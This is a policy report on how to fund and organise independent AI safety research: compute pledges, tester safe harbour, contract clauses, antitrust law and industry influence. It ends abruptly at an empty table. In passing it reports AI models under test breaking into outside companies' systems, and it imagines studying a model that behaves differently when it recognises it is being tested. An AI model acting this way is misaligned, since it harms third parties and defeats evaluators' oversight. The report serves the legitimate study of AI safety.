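### Nvidia's pledge to the UK

Nvidia pledged a much larger sum on 14 October 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia's announcement promises computing worth $50 million a year for five years. The main terms are:

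- The computing is for "agentic" safety and security research, meaning work on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- Most of it will go to the wider UK safety and security research community.
- The rest will support two university-led laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, and Imperial College London.
- UK cloud companies that are Nvidia's partners will provide the machines, which will be in the UK.

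At $3 per GPU hour, $50 million a year buys about 16.7 million hours, or roughly 35% of what Isambard-AI could supply. The annual amount is also larger than the Alignment Project's entire budget. But Nvidia has yet to agree on the providers, technical design and commercial terms, and the announcement includes no application procedure for researchers outside the named institutions.

A promise in dollars does not guarantee a set amount of computing time. If the providers charge $6 an hour instead of $3, the $50 million buys half as many hours. While the terms are still open, the government could ask for a minimum number of hours each year on a stated type of chip. Nvidia may also recover part of its spending if the cloud companies use the money to buy more Nvidia chips.

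Someone also has to pay the researchers who use the computers. If each researcher can make good use of 50,000 GPU hours a year, using 16.7 million hours would take about 330 researchers. At £80,000 each for salary and overheads, they would cost about £27 million a year, as much as the first round of the Alignment Project. Without new grants, much of the donated computing might go to teams that already have staff, or go unused.

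### Legal protection for outside testers

A researcher with an account and plenty of computing power may still break a company's rules by looking for faults in its models. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, so testers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March that year, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow set rules when testing a system.

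Klyman and colleagues proposed that Congress extend a planned safe harbour for social media research to generative AI. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounties, which are rewards for finding security flaws, to cover unsafe behaviour by AI models. They thought an exemption from copyright law alone would not be enough, because testers might still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

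Safety testing can create additional risk, although Klyman and colleagues argued that it does not because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A published method for bypassing safeguards can help people who would not have found it themselves, and an AI agent under test can attack someone else's system, as happened in 2026. A company can promise not to sue over the use of its own model, but it cannot waive the rights of a third party whose network the agent breaks into. The rules should therefore require testers to isolate dangerous experiments and to give the company time to fix a fault before they publish it.

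Some companies now invite selected evaluators to work inside them. Anthropic has committed to embedded third-party evaluators, an arrangement that McCandlish described as separate from METR's study. Such invitations protect only the organisations that receive them, so a doctoral student who finds a fault through an ordinary account still depends on the terms of service for protection.

Without waiting for a new law, a public funder could require every company that joins its programme to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow the programme's testing rules. The promise should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because losing access can end a project.

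### When access stops

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 and later resumed them. The pause may have been prudent, especially since models under test had broken into outside companies' systems that summer, but it shows that even an established evaluator cannot count on continuous access.

Interruptions are expensive for short projects. If a 12-month project with a budget of $1.5 million loses access to a model for six weeks, it loses nearly 12% of its time, worth about $173,000, while still paying most of its salaries. A longer halt could push the work past the date when the company retires the model, and then nobody could repeat the experiment.

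A research group can depend on AI companies for more than one study. KSL reported that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that it also uses the model access and tokens they provide (tokens are the units in which companies measure model use) for its own research and engineering. A company that withdrew its support could therefore disrupt work unrelated to its models.

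Contracts can limit the damage when a company withdraws access to a model. The company could agree to give notice except in an emergency, state its reason in writing and keep the tested version available until the project ends. It should not be able to withdraw access because it dislikes a result. The funder can choose projects that could continue on an open-weight model during an interruption, and extend the grant by the time lost.

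### Whether computing power is becoming scarcer than people

AI agents now do part of the research, which changes how much computing a researcher can use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day in October at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day.

A university could not match this from an ordinary grant. At $2,400 a day, one researcher's use would cost about $790,000 over 18 months of working days. The average Alignment Project grant is £450,000 (about $600,000), which also has to cover salaries. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, but an outsider would have to pay the list price for the same use.

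OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their agents for three months and, separately, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers work at a company that sells agents, but the answers suggest that a team with agents might get more done than a larger team without them.

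But the agents still fail often. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some kinds of software. Someone has to find out which attempts failed. This is particularly hard in safety research, where "no deception found" may mean that the model is honest or that the experiment was bad.

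More agents would also use more chips for the experiments themselves. Suppose a team runs four experiments a month, each needing 1,000 GPU hours, and agents raise the number to 12. The team would use up a three-month Gateway award in less than four weeks, and would have three times as many results to check each month. Computing power could easily become the tighter limit for well-defined experiments, but people who can choose the questions and recognise a wrong answer would still be scarce. A funder that doubles a team's computing budget should therefore ask who will check the extra results, and pay for that person's time.

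## Agreeing on patents, publication, secrecy and competition law

Partners that have money, staff and access to a model still need a contract. In an imagined project, a US university and a nonprofit have a $1.2 million federal grant and 12 months to test whether an AI company's unreleased model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The university runs the experiments, the nonprofit contributes a deception test it has already built, and the company provides the model but no money.

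The table lists the clauses they are most likely to argue about. The compromises are common in research contracts, but no law requires them.

| Clause | What the researchers want | What the company wants | Usual compromise | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Results** | To own what they invent and keep building on it | To use the results freely | The inventor's employer owns them, and the company gets a free, non-exclusive licence | The university needs permission to run its own test on a rival's model |
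| **Background property** | To keep control of their earlier tools | To keep control of its model and code | Each side lists what it brought and lends it for the project only | The finished code doesn't work without a tool that outsiders can't get |
| **Open licence** | To let anyone reuse the work | To keep details of its model away from rivals | An open licence for tests and code, but not for the model | The release leaves out what others need to repeat the study |
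| **Publication** | To publish promptly and in full | To remove secrets and fix faults first | One review of 30 to 60 days, with no veto | Each new draft starts another review |
| **People and security** | To choose the best staff | To limit who can see the model | A list of approved people and agreed safeguards | A student joins the project and waits months for access |

### Ownership of the results

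Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, US universities, nonprofits and small businesses may keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money. In return, they must report each invention to the funding agency, share royalties with the inventor and give the government a free licence. If the owner does too little to bring the invention into use, the agency can require it to license the invention to others.

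The Bayh-Dole Act doesn't decide who first owns an invention. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had promised to assign his future inventions to the university, but then signed a form at a biotechnology company that assigned them to the company immediately. The Supreme Court held that the Act did not override the company's form. In the imagined project, a doctoral student could make the same mistake by accepting the company's standard terms to get a login. The project agreement should state that it takes priority over anything an individual researcher signs.

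Joint inventions need a separate rule. If one of the company's engineers helps invent the detector, the company may become a co-owner of the patent. In the United States, each co-owner can license the patent without the other's consent, unless they have agreed otherwise. In the UK, a co-owner needs the other's consent to license it.

The UK has no equivalent of Bayh-Dole, but the outcome is usually similar. Inventions that employees make as part of their normal duties generally belong to the employer, and public funders normally let the employer keep them. Many partners start from the Lambert agreements, a free set of model contracts that a government-backed group first published in 2005. In some versions the university owns the results and the company gets a licence. In others the company owns them, and one version lets the university publish only with the company's consent.

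University ownership of a safety test is much better than company ownership. A company that owned the test could stop the university from using it on other companies' models, or from using it again after an embarrassing result. With a non-exclusive licence from the university, the company can still run the test on every model it trains.

Most AI safety research produces code, data and papers, which Bayh-Dole doesn't cover unless they contain a patentable invention. The contract has to deal with these outputs separately, and the licence matters most for them.

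### Background property and open licences

In its June 2026 request for information on AI Forge, DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept a shared intellectual property framework. It preferred open-source licences, such as the MIT License. By the first funding cycle, the programme was encouraging Apache 2.0 instead, according to GovSignals. Teams may use an equally permissive licence if the government approves.

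Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the code, but only Apache 2.0 expressly covers patents. Anyone who contributes code under it also licenses the patents needed to use that contribution. A university could therefore own a patent on the detector under Bayh-Dole but could not charge a bank for using the released code. It could still charge a company that wrote its own version of the method, though few safety tools are likely to earn much that way.

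Applicants to AI Forge must also disclose their background intellectual property, meaning the patents, code and know-how they owned before the project. This includes property they already share under a permissive licence. They don't have to check at the abstract stage whether the project might infringe someone else's patents, so teams that may not win funding avoid a costly search.

The nonprofit's deception test shows why disclosure matters. If the test's licence forbids commercial use and the new detector relies on the test, a bank can download the detector but cannot lawfully run the whole system. If the partners notice this before work begins, the nonprofit could change the licence or the university could budget for a replacement. If they find out in month 11, the nonprofit can demand a high price for changing the licence.

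The company's main background property is its model. A rival with detailed records of the model's internal computations might learn something about how the company built it, so the company will want to keep those records secret. Other researchers, however, need them to check the study. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code and full results for an open-weight model, but only summary results for the company's model. Outsiders can then check the method, although they still have to trust the partners about the company's model.

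Releasing the whole test could also let a developer train a model on the published questions, and the model would then pass without being any safer. The partners may want to keep some questions back for later use. Before signing, they should ask the funder whether its open-licence rule allows this.

### Publication review

A company has two good reasons to read a paper before publication, though neither requires giving the company a veto. The paper might reveal a trade secret, or it might explain how to bypass the safeguards on a model that people are about to use.

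The contract can give the company 30 days to mark any confidential information it supplied that appears in a draft paper. The researchers remove that information but keep their findings. If someone wants to patent an invention, the contract can allow another 30 to 60 days, because in many countries publishing first can destroy the right to a patent. Three 30-day reviews would take a quarter of a 12-month project, so the contract should allow one review per paper, with a second only for new material. If the company doesn't reply in time, the researchers should be free to publish.

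Dangerous details need a different rule, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company. In computer security, researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a fault before they publish it. The university could likewise announce immediately that the model behaves differently in tests, but wait 90 days before publishing instructions for triggering the behaviour. If a fault has no fix, the partners need an independent expert to advise on what to leave out of the publication.

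A US university can also lose an exemption from export rules if it accepts a veto over publication. These rules restrict sending certain technology abroad, and they count showing it to a foreign national in the United States as an export unless that person is a US permanent resident. The results of "fundamental research" are exempt. To qualify, researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

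The rules allow a sponsor to review a paper for two purposes without ending the exemption: to protect patent rights, if the delay is only temporary, and to prevent the accidental release of confidential information that the sponsor supplied. If the university lets a company block any result it dislikes, the exemption ends. The university then has to check whether the export rules control each result, even though much AI research is not on the control lists and may need no licence. If the rules do control a result, the university may need a government licence before a foreign doctoral student can see the data from their own experiment.

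The clause on dangerous detail could cause the same problem if it lets the company decide what to remove. It is safer for the researchers to make the final decision after hearing the company's concerns. The university's export control office should read the exact wording, because a court or agency might not treat a safety delay as one of the two permitted reviews.

Even without a veto, the exemption covers only the results. Unpublished code or model weights that the company hands over are still subject to the export rules, so it should say in writing before the project starts whether it is supplying anything controlled.

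### People and security

AI Forge requires all its projects to qualify as fundamental research, but only US citizens and permanent residents may lead them as principal investigator or co-principal investigator. In June, DARPA expected to apply the same limit to other key researchers, but the rules for the first cycle allowed someone on an H-1B work visa to serve as a faculty researcher or technical lead.

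According to GovSignals, every participant who is not a US citizen must submit a form that justifies their involvement, complete another form and upload two identity documents. This includes permanent residents, even though they may lead a project. A team can name people in its abstract before the government approves them, but they need approval to take part in the pitch phase.

A team with a citizen as lead, a permanent resident as co-lead, a postdoctoral researcher on an H-1B visa and two foreign students would need four sets of forms. Only an investigator or co-investigator may present on Pitch Day, so the postdoctoral researcher cannot, even if they know the method best. Some universities refuse contracts that restrict staff by nationality. A university should compare these terms with its own policy before it submits the one abstract it is allowed.

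The security terms require universities to have only basic safeguards for federal contract information, equivalent to the lowest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity standard. These include limiting access to authorised users and protecting computers against malicious code. A university can apply while it is still setting them up. The safeguards would not be enough for a company that wanted to protect the weights of an unreleased model. This was not a problem in the first cycle because teams used models through the cloud rather than hosting them.

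Universities also have secrets to protect. When DARPA requested information, it warned them that outside advisers, including representatives of frontier companies that later joined the forum, could read their responses. A university with an unpublished idea would have been wise to describe its experience and leave the idea out.

### When a rival company joins

The imagined project carries little risk under competition law when only one company takes part, because neither the university nor the nonprofit sells AI models. The risk grows if a second AI company offers its own unreleased model for the same tests.

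Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that much depends on an agreement's exact terms, and that uncertainty alone can deter companies from working together.

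The following ranking is a rough guide to what the two companies could share or agree:

| Exchange or agreement | Risk |
|---|---|
| Test methods, descriptions of attacks, ways to fix a fault | Low |
| Test results for unreleased models | Moderate, because they may show how close a product is to launch |
| Prices, costs, customers, release dates, plans for buying chips | High |
| A promise that neither will release a model until both pass | Very high |

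The top row resembles what US agencies accepted in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical information about threats, not competitively sensitive information such as prices, output or strategic plans. The university can lower the risk in the second row by receiving the results for both models, returning to each company only its own, and publishing the lessons that apply to both.

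#### What the US research act does

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* gives joint research in the U.S. two main protections. First, courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason and cannot condemn it automatically. Second, a venture that notifies the government owes only single damages if it loses a lawsuit. Customers who proved a loss of $10 million could normally recover $30 million, but only $10 million plus interest from a notified venture. They could recover their legal costs in either case.

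The first protection is automatic, as a manual from the U.S. Department of Justice confirms, but the second depends on notification. The partners have to:

1. sign a written agreement
2. tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days, who the partners are and what they plan to do
3. report any change of membership within 90 days

One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice, and the limit on damages applies from publication or, if no notice appears, from the end of the 30 days. The limit covers only lawsuits filed after that. Partners that take the full 90 days to file could spend the first four months of a 12-month project without this protection. Filing on the day they sign would cut the gap to a month at most. The notice names the partners and describes the work in general terms, while the rest of the filing stays confidential.

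Notification is not approval. The agencies can still investigate, and the partners cannot tell a court that official silence showed their project was lawful.

The Act covers experiments, testing and exchanges of research information, so the imagined project should qualify. It excludes exchanges about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require. It also excludes limits on a partner's other research unless they are needed to protect confidential information or the venture's results. A clause forbidding the second company from working with any other university would probably fall outside the Act.

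A promise to delay a release also falls outside the Act, which excludes agreements that restrict what partners produce or sell on their own. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable form of safety cooperation but is also the one that carries the most legal risk. Verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

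A court may not accept safety as a defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat AI differently because many of the people at risk are neither buyers nor sellers, but companies cannot count on that. A research contract should therefore not cover release decisions, which each company can make for itself after reading its own results.

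#### The EU exemption

An EU regulation that runs until 2035 exempts many research agreements in advance from the ban on anticompetitive agreements. If the partners compete, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25% when they sign. All partners must have full access to the final results for further research and for use in products, although a university can agree to use them only for research. The partners lose the exemption if they limit each other's output or sales, or stop each other from doing independent research in the same field after the project ends.

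Two leading AI companies might well have a combined market share above 25%. Exceeding that limit would not make their project illegal, but they would have to show that its benefits outweigh any harm to competition. The UK has a similar exemption with the same limit, so a project across all three jurisdictions needs three separate checks.

### Whether anyone has cleared or challenged joint safety work

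As of late November 2026, no US court seems to have ruled on joint AI safety research, and neither US antitrust agency seems to have formally cleared such a project. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

The one major lawsuit concerns the pace of development. On 18 September 2026, paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies largely on public statements from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. The Legal 500's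 *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that the alleged agreement is still illegal.

In November, a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. A test of two models has little in common with the alleged slowdown, but a careless email about release dates, sent during a research project, could become evidence in a similar case.

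US officials have been fairly relaxed about safety research but much less relaxed about antitrust exemptions. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier AI company with a concern, Mondaq reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and said the three companies had been working together on it for several weeks.

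These statements don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Written guidance would help more, but in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Some senators, however, had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

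Until there is guidance, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a specific plan. Asking takes effort, and the answer might be unwelcome. For a small project that shares only test methods, notification under the research act is probably enough. A programme that shares results from several unreleased models has more reason to ask for a letter, and a public funder could request a meeting on behalf of all the partners.

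### How long the contract takes

There seems to be no good public measure of how long AI safety contracts take to negotiate. The best clue is that DARPA asked universities about signing subcontracts within 30 days, which suggests it didn't expect this to be routine. In its question, DARPA gave intellectual property rights and publication restrictions as examples of terms that can trigger a long review. It didn't present these examples as findings, and it doesn't appear to have published the answers.

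Delay is especially harmful to research on unreleased models. If the company in the imagined project plans to release its model in five months and the contract takes four, the researchers have one month to find a fault before the public starts using the model. The nonprofit may have even less time, because it needs a second contract, with the university, that passes on the government's terms.

The partners can do some of this work before the funder chooses a winner. The university can agree a master contract with the company, so each new project needs only a short annex. It can also send the publication clause to its export control office and start the paperwork for foreign staff. The UK's Alignment Project typically refuses to negotiate its terms, which saves time, but a company that lends an unreleased model will rarely accept a contract it didn't help write. A funder could offer two or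 three approved versions of each difficult clause and let the partners choose.

Funders could also collect the missing data with little effort. For each project, they would record the dates of selection, signature and first access to the model, and which clause the partners settled last. After 20 or 30 projects, they would know which clause to rewrite.

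## Keeping research independent of the companies involved

A company with no contractual veto over publication can still influence which questions researchers ask, how they carry out and report a study, and what they hope to get from the company afterwards.

Suppose a company offers $5 million for research on how users trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers, and nothing for research on whether its own training methods teach models to deceive. Every study could be honest, yet the public would learn much more about misuse than about the product. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial distraction", and give the example of Coca-Cola funding research on the link between inactivity and obesity. A company can also choose researchers whose views already suit it, without interfering in their work.

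Reporting choices can matter just as much. Suppose researchers test a model for deception in 20 situations and find it in one, with a p-value of 0.01 (if the model were honest in that situation, a result at least this strong would occur by chance 1% of the time). A common correction for running many tests divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025. The finding is then no longer statistically significant, and the company can truthfully announce that the study found no significant deception.

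Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar case at Meta. The company's researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. A joint study with academics on the 2020 US election applied a stricter rule. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, but the p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction for multiple tests, so the effect did not count as significant. Such correction is good practice, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but few readers would notice how much the conclusions depended on the rule used.

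Influence is hardest to see when it comes from a researcher's hopes for future access or a job. A postdoctoral researcher who finds a serious fault in a company's model may need the next model for her next paper, and the company may be the best-paying employer in her field. She may write "some evidence" instead of "clear evidence" without anyone asking her to. According to Columbia Business School, one in five university researchers who go on to work for companies that fund research join the one that funded theirs. Companies naturally hire people whose work they know, so this doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. OpenAI has promised that its money did not affect which projects the Alignment Project chose, but a promise like that doesn't cover the influence of a researcher's own hopes.

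### Company sponsorship in medicine

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in the company-sponsored studies.

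| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Blinding is adequate | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently sponsored studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would too. Cochrane rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate and the evidence on favourable conclusions as low. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

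By most standard measures of method, the company-sponsored studies were no worse than the others, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reviewer who checks only for sound methods would therefore probably miss the bias. Some of it may come from earlier choices, such as which rival drug to use for comparison. Some of the difference in results may not be bias, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

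Sharing the cost with other funders may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with company sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Other funders may choose different kinds of trials, which could explain part of the gap.

### When private money replaces federal money

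In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied how cuts in federal funding affect academics. They used grant records from 22 US universities for 2001–2017 and looked for temporary cuts of at least 40% in federal funding for a narrow field. They compared researchers in those fields with researchers in fields without such cuts, before and after the cuts.

The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields that received any private money, their private funding rose by 29%, which made up for part of the loss. Their work changed too:

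- Publications fell by about 15%, mostly through the loss of more basic and more cited papers.
- The chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality.
- The chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80% of its average level.

Of the patents that went to private companies, more than 40% went to the company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the study by Babina and colleagues, also found that researchers who got a larger share of their funding from the federal government were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

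These researchers had less money as well as money from different sources, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes. Babina and colleagues argue that a shortage of money alone would not have increased patenting, which seems right. Their results may not fully apply to AI safety research, because it produces few patents and they counted publications in PubMed, a mainly biomedical database. The most likely lesson for a safety fund is that a dollar of company money will produce less open research than a dollar of public money. The US government took the opposite view in 2004, when it cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million and gave rising corporate funding as one reason.

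### Company money and ties in AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers. These figures don't include company money that researchers received for other work or didn't acknowledge.

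*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. About 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. Fewer than 3% came from companies alone, so most papers with a company author also had authors from elsewhere. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a simple statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper.

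Research on social media suggests what such a rule might uncover. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified them in only 20%. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the papers for which the researchers could check this, and none of the published papers disclosed it.

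They also found that ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations, such as companies having data that suit one subject better. A "tie" could be as little as one paper written with a company employee several years earlier.

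None of these three studies tested whether company money changed what researchers found, and there seems to be no equivalent of the Cochrane review for AI safety. The medical ratios should not be applied to AI, for several reasons:

- A drug trial usually asks whether a product works. Much safety research develops a method, so no result clearly favours the sponsor.
- An alarming result can also suit a company, for example if it makes a rival's open-weight models look dangerous or its own models look powerful.
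- Independent doctors can test a drug once it is on sale, but outsiders cannot study the internal computations of a closed model without its developer.
- Repeating a drug trial can take years, whereas repeating an experiment on an open-weight model may take days.

The last difference should make bias in AI research easier to catch, while the one before it should make it harder. Nobody has measured the overall effect, so a funder has reason to protect against bias without assuming every company-funded result is wrong.

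### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has produced research with money from both a regulator and the companies it regulates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides about half of HEI's core funding, and vehicle and engine makers provide the rest. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's share at $25 million for 2015–2020. An equal contribution from industry would bring the total to about $10 million a year.

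HEI grew out of a dispute between vehicle companies and EPA, according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written by HEI's then president. A 1977 law required the companies to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. The companies and EPA distrusted each other, and both produced "dueling, defensive science". Their leaders agreed to set up an institute that both sides could believe.

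Greenbaum describes a structure that separates the sponsors from the research in several steps:

1. The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a review committee without asking the sponsors for approval.
3. Sponsors and others suggest priorities for a five-year research plan.
4. The research committee chooses the studies through open competition.
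5. The separate review committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary on it.
6. HEI publishes every result, positive or negative, with the commentary.

Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis, including those that failed. HEI has access to all the underlying data. It takes no position on policy because its board worries that, if it did, people would read later results as support for that position.

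Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), such as Ford, still have some influence over the research questions, but much less over how a study is conducted and reported. Researchers also have less reason to worry that embarrassing Ford will lose them future funding, because a committee that Ford did not choose decides on their next grant application. But HEI can't stop researchers from wanting to please Ford in the hope of a job there.

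### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI faced its best-known test in the 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study for the American Cancer Society (ACS), with 552,138 adults, found a 17% difference. In 1997, EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles in the air. Industry and members of Congress questioned the findings, and some demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

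Harvard and the ACS asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis and gave it access to the data. According to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), a panel of experts chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. The team first audited a sample of the original records, then repeated the calculations and found increases of 28% and 18%, close to the original 26% and 17%.

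Krewski's team then tried other statistical models and added factors the original researchers had left out. The link between pollution and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities or for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant. It tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school. A separate panel reviewed the work, and HEI published it with comments from the original researchers.

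HEI got half its money from vehicle makers, yet it confirmed findings that supported stricter air pollution rules. It also settled a dispute over confidential data without releasing the data. One case does not prove that HEI is always impartial, and most of this account comes from HEI itself. But it is a good sign that its structure kept the research independent when the sponsors had a lot to lose.

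### What an AI version would need

Other programmes can copy HEI's structure. HEI Energy, a newer programme on oil and gas, arranges its committees the same way. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the AI safety bulletin, already supports HEI's work outside the United States, so it is familiar with the structure.

If an AI institute received $40 million a year, half from the government and half in equal shares from five frontier companies, each company would provide $4 million, or 10% of the budget. HEI's 2025 annual report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors (Health Effects Institute, 2025). The report doesn't break down their payments, but on average each provides less than 3% of HEI's budget. An AI company that threatened to leave would therefore have more power over its institute than one of these makers has over HEI, so the companies should commit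 their money for several years at a time.

The bigger difference is that in AI, the sponsors hold the evidence. Harvard and the ACS were not HEI's sponsors, and they wanted a reanalysis to defend their work. An AI company could pay its $4 million and then refuse access to the model the institute most needs to test. Membership should therefore require companies to agree, before anyone knows the results, to provide access, and the institute should choose which version of a model to test. The company should keep that version available until the work is finished, which could mean two years if the work takes as long as Krewski's did.

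When vehicle makers joined HEI, the law already required them to test their emissions. AI companies in the United States do not seem to have a comparable federal duty, so they have less to gain from a shared institute. If Congress required independent testing, the institute could offer companies a credible way to comply.

Unbiased committee members might also be hard to find. In the social media study, authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had ties to the companies. If AI safety is similar, a rule against all past ties could exclude most experts. The institute could instead ban current ties, disclose older ones, and recruit some members from fields such as statistics and aviation safety.

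The public half of the money is also at some risk. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists EPA's Office of Research and Development, but EPA began to break up that office in September 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development*. HEI still listed EPA as a sponsor in its annual report for that year.

### The case for working closely with companies

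Too much distance from the companies can make research useless. Suppose a university spends a year studying how an older open-weight model recognizes that it is being tested, while the leading companies have changed their training methods and the problem now takes a different form. An engineer at one of those companies could have told the researchers this. Company staff know how they built a model, which fixes failed and what users complain about. Some experiments, such as changing how a frontier model is trained, may be impossible without the companies' help.

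Companies often discover harms first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article cites as examples Exxon's accurate early forecasts of global warming and Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. These examples support working with company researchers, but both companies kept their findings to themselves, which is a reason not to leave the research to them.

Other researchers evidently find company-funded work useful. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with no declared funding. Better equipment and publicity may explain some of the gap, and company-funded papers increasingly cite each other. Still, a fund that excluded companies would lose contact with some of the field's most influential research.

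HEI's practice seems a sensible compromise. Companies can suggest questions, explain their systems and point out factual mistakes, while people outside the companies choose the projects, analyse the data and write the conclusions. When only company staff can run an experiment, outside researchers can still set the plan in advance and check the records afterwards.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents |
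|---|---|
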